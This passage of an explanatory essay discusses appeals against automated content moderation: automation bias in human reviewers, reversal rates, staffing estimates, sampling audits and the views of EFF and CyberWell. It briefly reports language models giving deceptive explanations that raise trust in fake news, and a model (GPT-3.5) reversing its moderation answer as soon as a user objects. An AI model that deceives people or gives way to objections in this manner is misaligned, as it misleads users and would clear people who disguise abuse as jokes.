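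A convincing explanation can also do harm if the decision is wrong. The gardener who reads a fluent account of why her joke counted as a personal attack may drop a complaint she should have won. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites a study in which deceptive explanations by language models could increase trust in fake news more than honest ones did. A platform that measures only users' satisfaction with its explanations could mistake persuasive explanations for fair decisions, so it would also need to check whether people with good grounds still complain.

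### Whether the human step is worth having

A human reviewer is of little use if he approves whatever the software decided. Griffin and Stallman warn of this, citing research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's decision. They argue that more complaints would only make overworked moderators approve decisions without scrutiny more often. Moderators in *Power Echoes* differed in how far they trusted AI in general. One said it solved many problems in daily work, while another complained that it sometimes made things up. Such attitudes can affect a moderator's decision whether or not the AI is right about the comment.

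Reviewers who defer to the software could reject many valid complaints. Suppose 400 of 1,000 complaints deserve to succeed. A reviewer who follows the software in 80% of cases, and judges the rest correctly, would reverse only about 80 decisions. The company could truthfully report that a person had supervised every complaint, even though the reviewer had rejected about 320 valid ones.

Actual reversal rates suggest that most platforms do more than this. A company whose reviewers upheld every decision wouldn't reverse 39% of contested ones, though the reports don't show whether people or a second automated check found the mistakes. YouTube's rate of 10% may mean that its first decisions are better or that its reviewers defer to them too readily. YouTube may also get more groundless complaints, since it imposed 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions that platforms issued for such complaints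 in the same six months.

Having people review every appeal would take a lot of labour, but the largest companies could manage it. At two minutes each, the 45.3 million complaints in Maynard's count would take about 1.5 million hours to review. If each full-time reviewer works 900 hours in six months, the platforms would need roughly 1,700 reviewers between them, or 8,400 at ten minutes per complaint. Facebook alone had 15,000 moderators in 2024, according to Griffin and Stallman. More people would probably complain if the reviews were better, and each language needs its own reviewers, but these figures don't suggest that human review of appeals is impossible.

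Griffin and Stallman mainly object that a quick look by a badly paid worker helps nobody. They read the Act as requiring people to supervise the complaint system rather than examine every complaint. Experts would review representative samples of decisions and use what they learn to correct the software. Anyone who loses an entire account would generally get to speak to a person. Husovec reads the same article as requiring at least a proper response to the objections a user raises.

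Sampling works well for finding a fault that affects thousands of posts, such as a model that treats the word "you" as a sign of abuse. It works less well for faults that affect a small group. If speakers of one dialect write 2% of the removed posts, a representative sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of theirs, too few for a reliable error rate, so the experts would have to sample that group more heavily. If the gardener's joke isn't in the sample, someone still needs to review her complaint.

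Human moderators vary, as those on r/ChangeMyView did, so the outcome of an appeal can depend on who is on duty. Defenders of automation can argue that a machine would at least treat everyone alike, and Katsaros and Kim argue that the conditions for a fair process can be built into algorithmic decisions too. But consistency doesn't help people whose comments the system consistently misclassifies. If the model that wrongly removed a comment also reviews the appeal, without any new information, it will probably make the same mistake again.

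An appeal is most useful when it adds something the first decision lacked. The gardener can supply the missing fact about the cactus, and a language model could use it as well as a person could. Deciding whether to believe her is harder. A model that changes its answer as soon as someone objects, as GPT-3.5 did over a pun, would also clear a bully who says he was joking. A human moderator can be fooled too, but one who knows both members is more likely to spot the lie.

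The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants a stricter rule than the one Griffin and Stallman find in the Act. The first of eight recommendations in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) is that automation should help human moderators, not replace them. Another is that users should be able to appeal and provide context, and that human moderators should decide appeals promptly. EFF also wants companies to disclose when they use automation, audit it for bias, assess its effect on human rights and hold their suppliers to the same standards. It asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation or dictate design choices that favour or disfavour particular speech.

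EFF accepts that automation has benefits but wants people to decide appeals because automated systems still make mistakes, particularly in languages with little training data. That is a strong argument for reviewers who know the language, but it doesn't justify sending the appeal to someone who reads the comment through a translation tool and has a few seconds to decide.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, has also invited public comments on the use of language models in moderation. CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, submitted *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*. The group expects the models to improve explanations and free people for complex cases, but it worries about users who disguise hatred as humour. Its example is an Instagram video that used a juice box emoji to mean Jews, because "juice"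 sounds like "Jews". A moderator who didn't know the code could wrongly restore such a post on appeal, just as a model could wrongly leave it up. These are one campaign group's views, and the Board may reach different ones.
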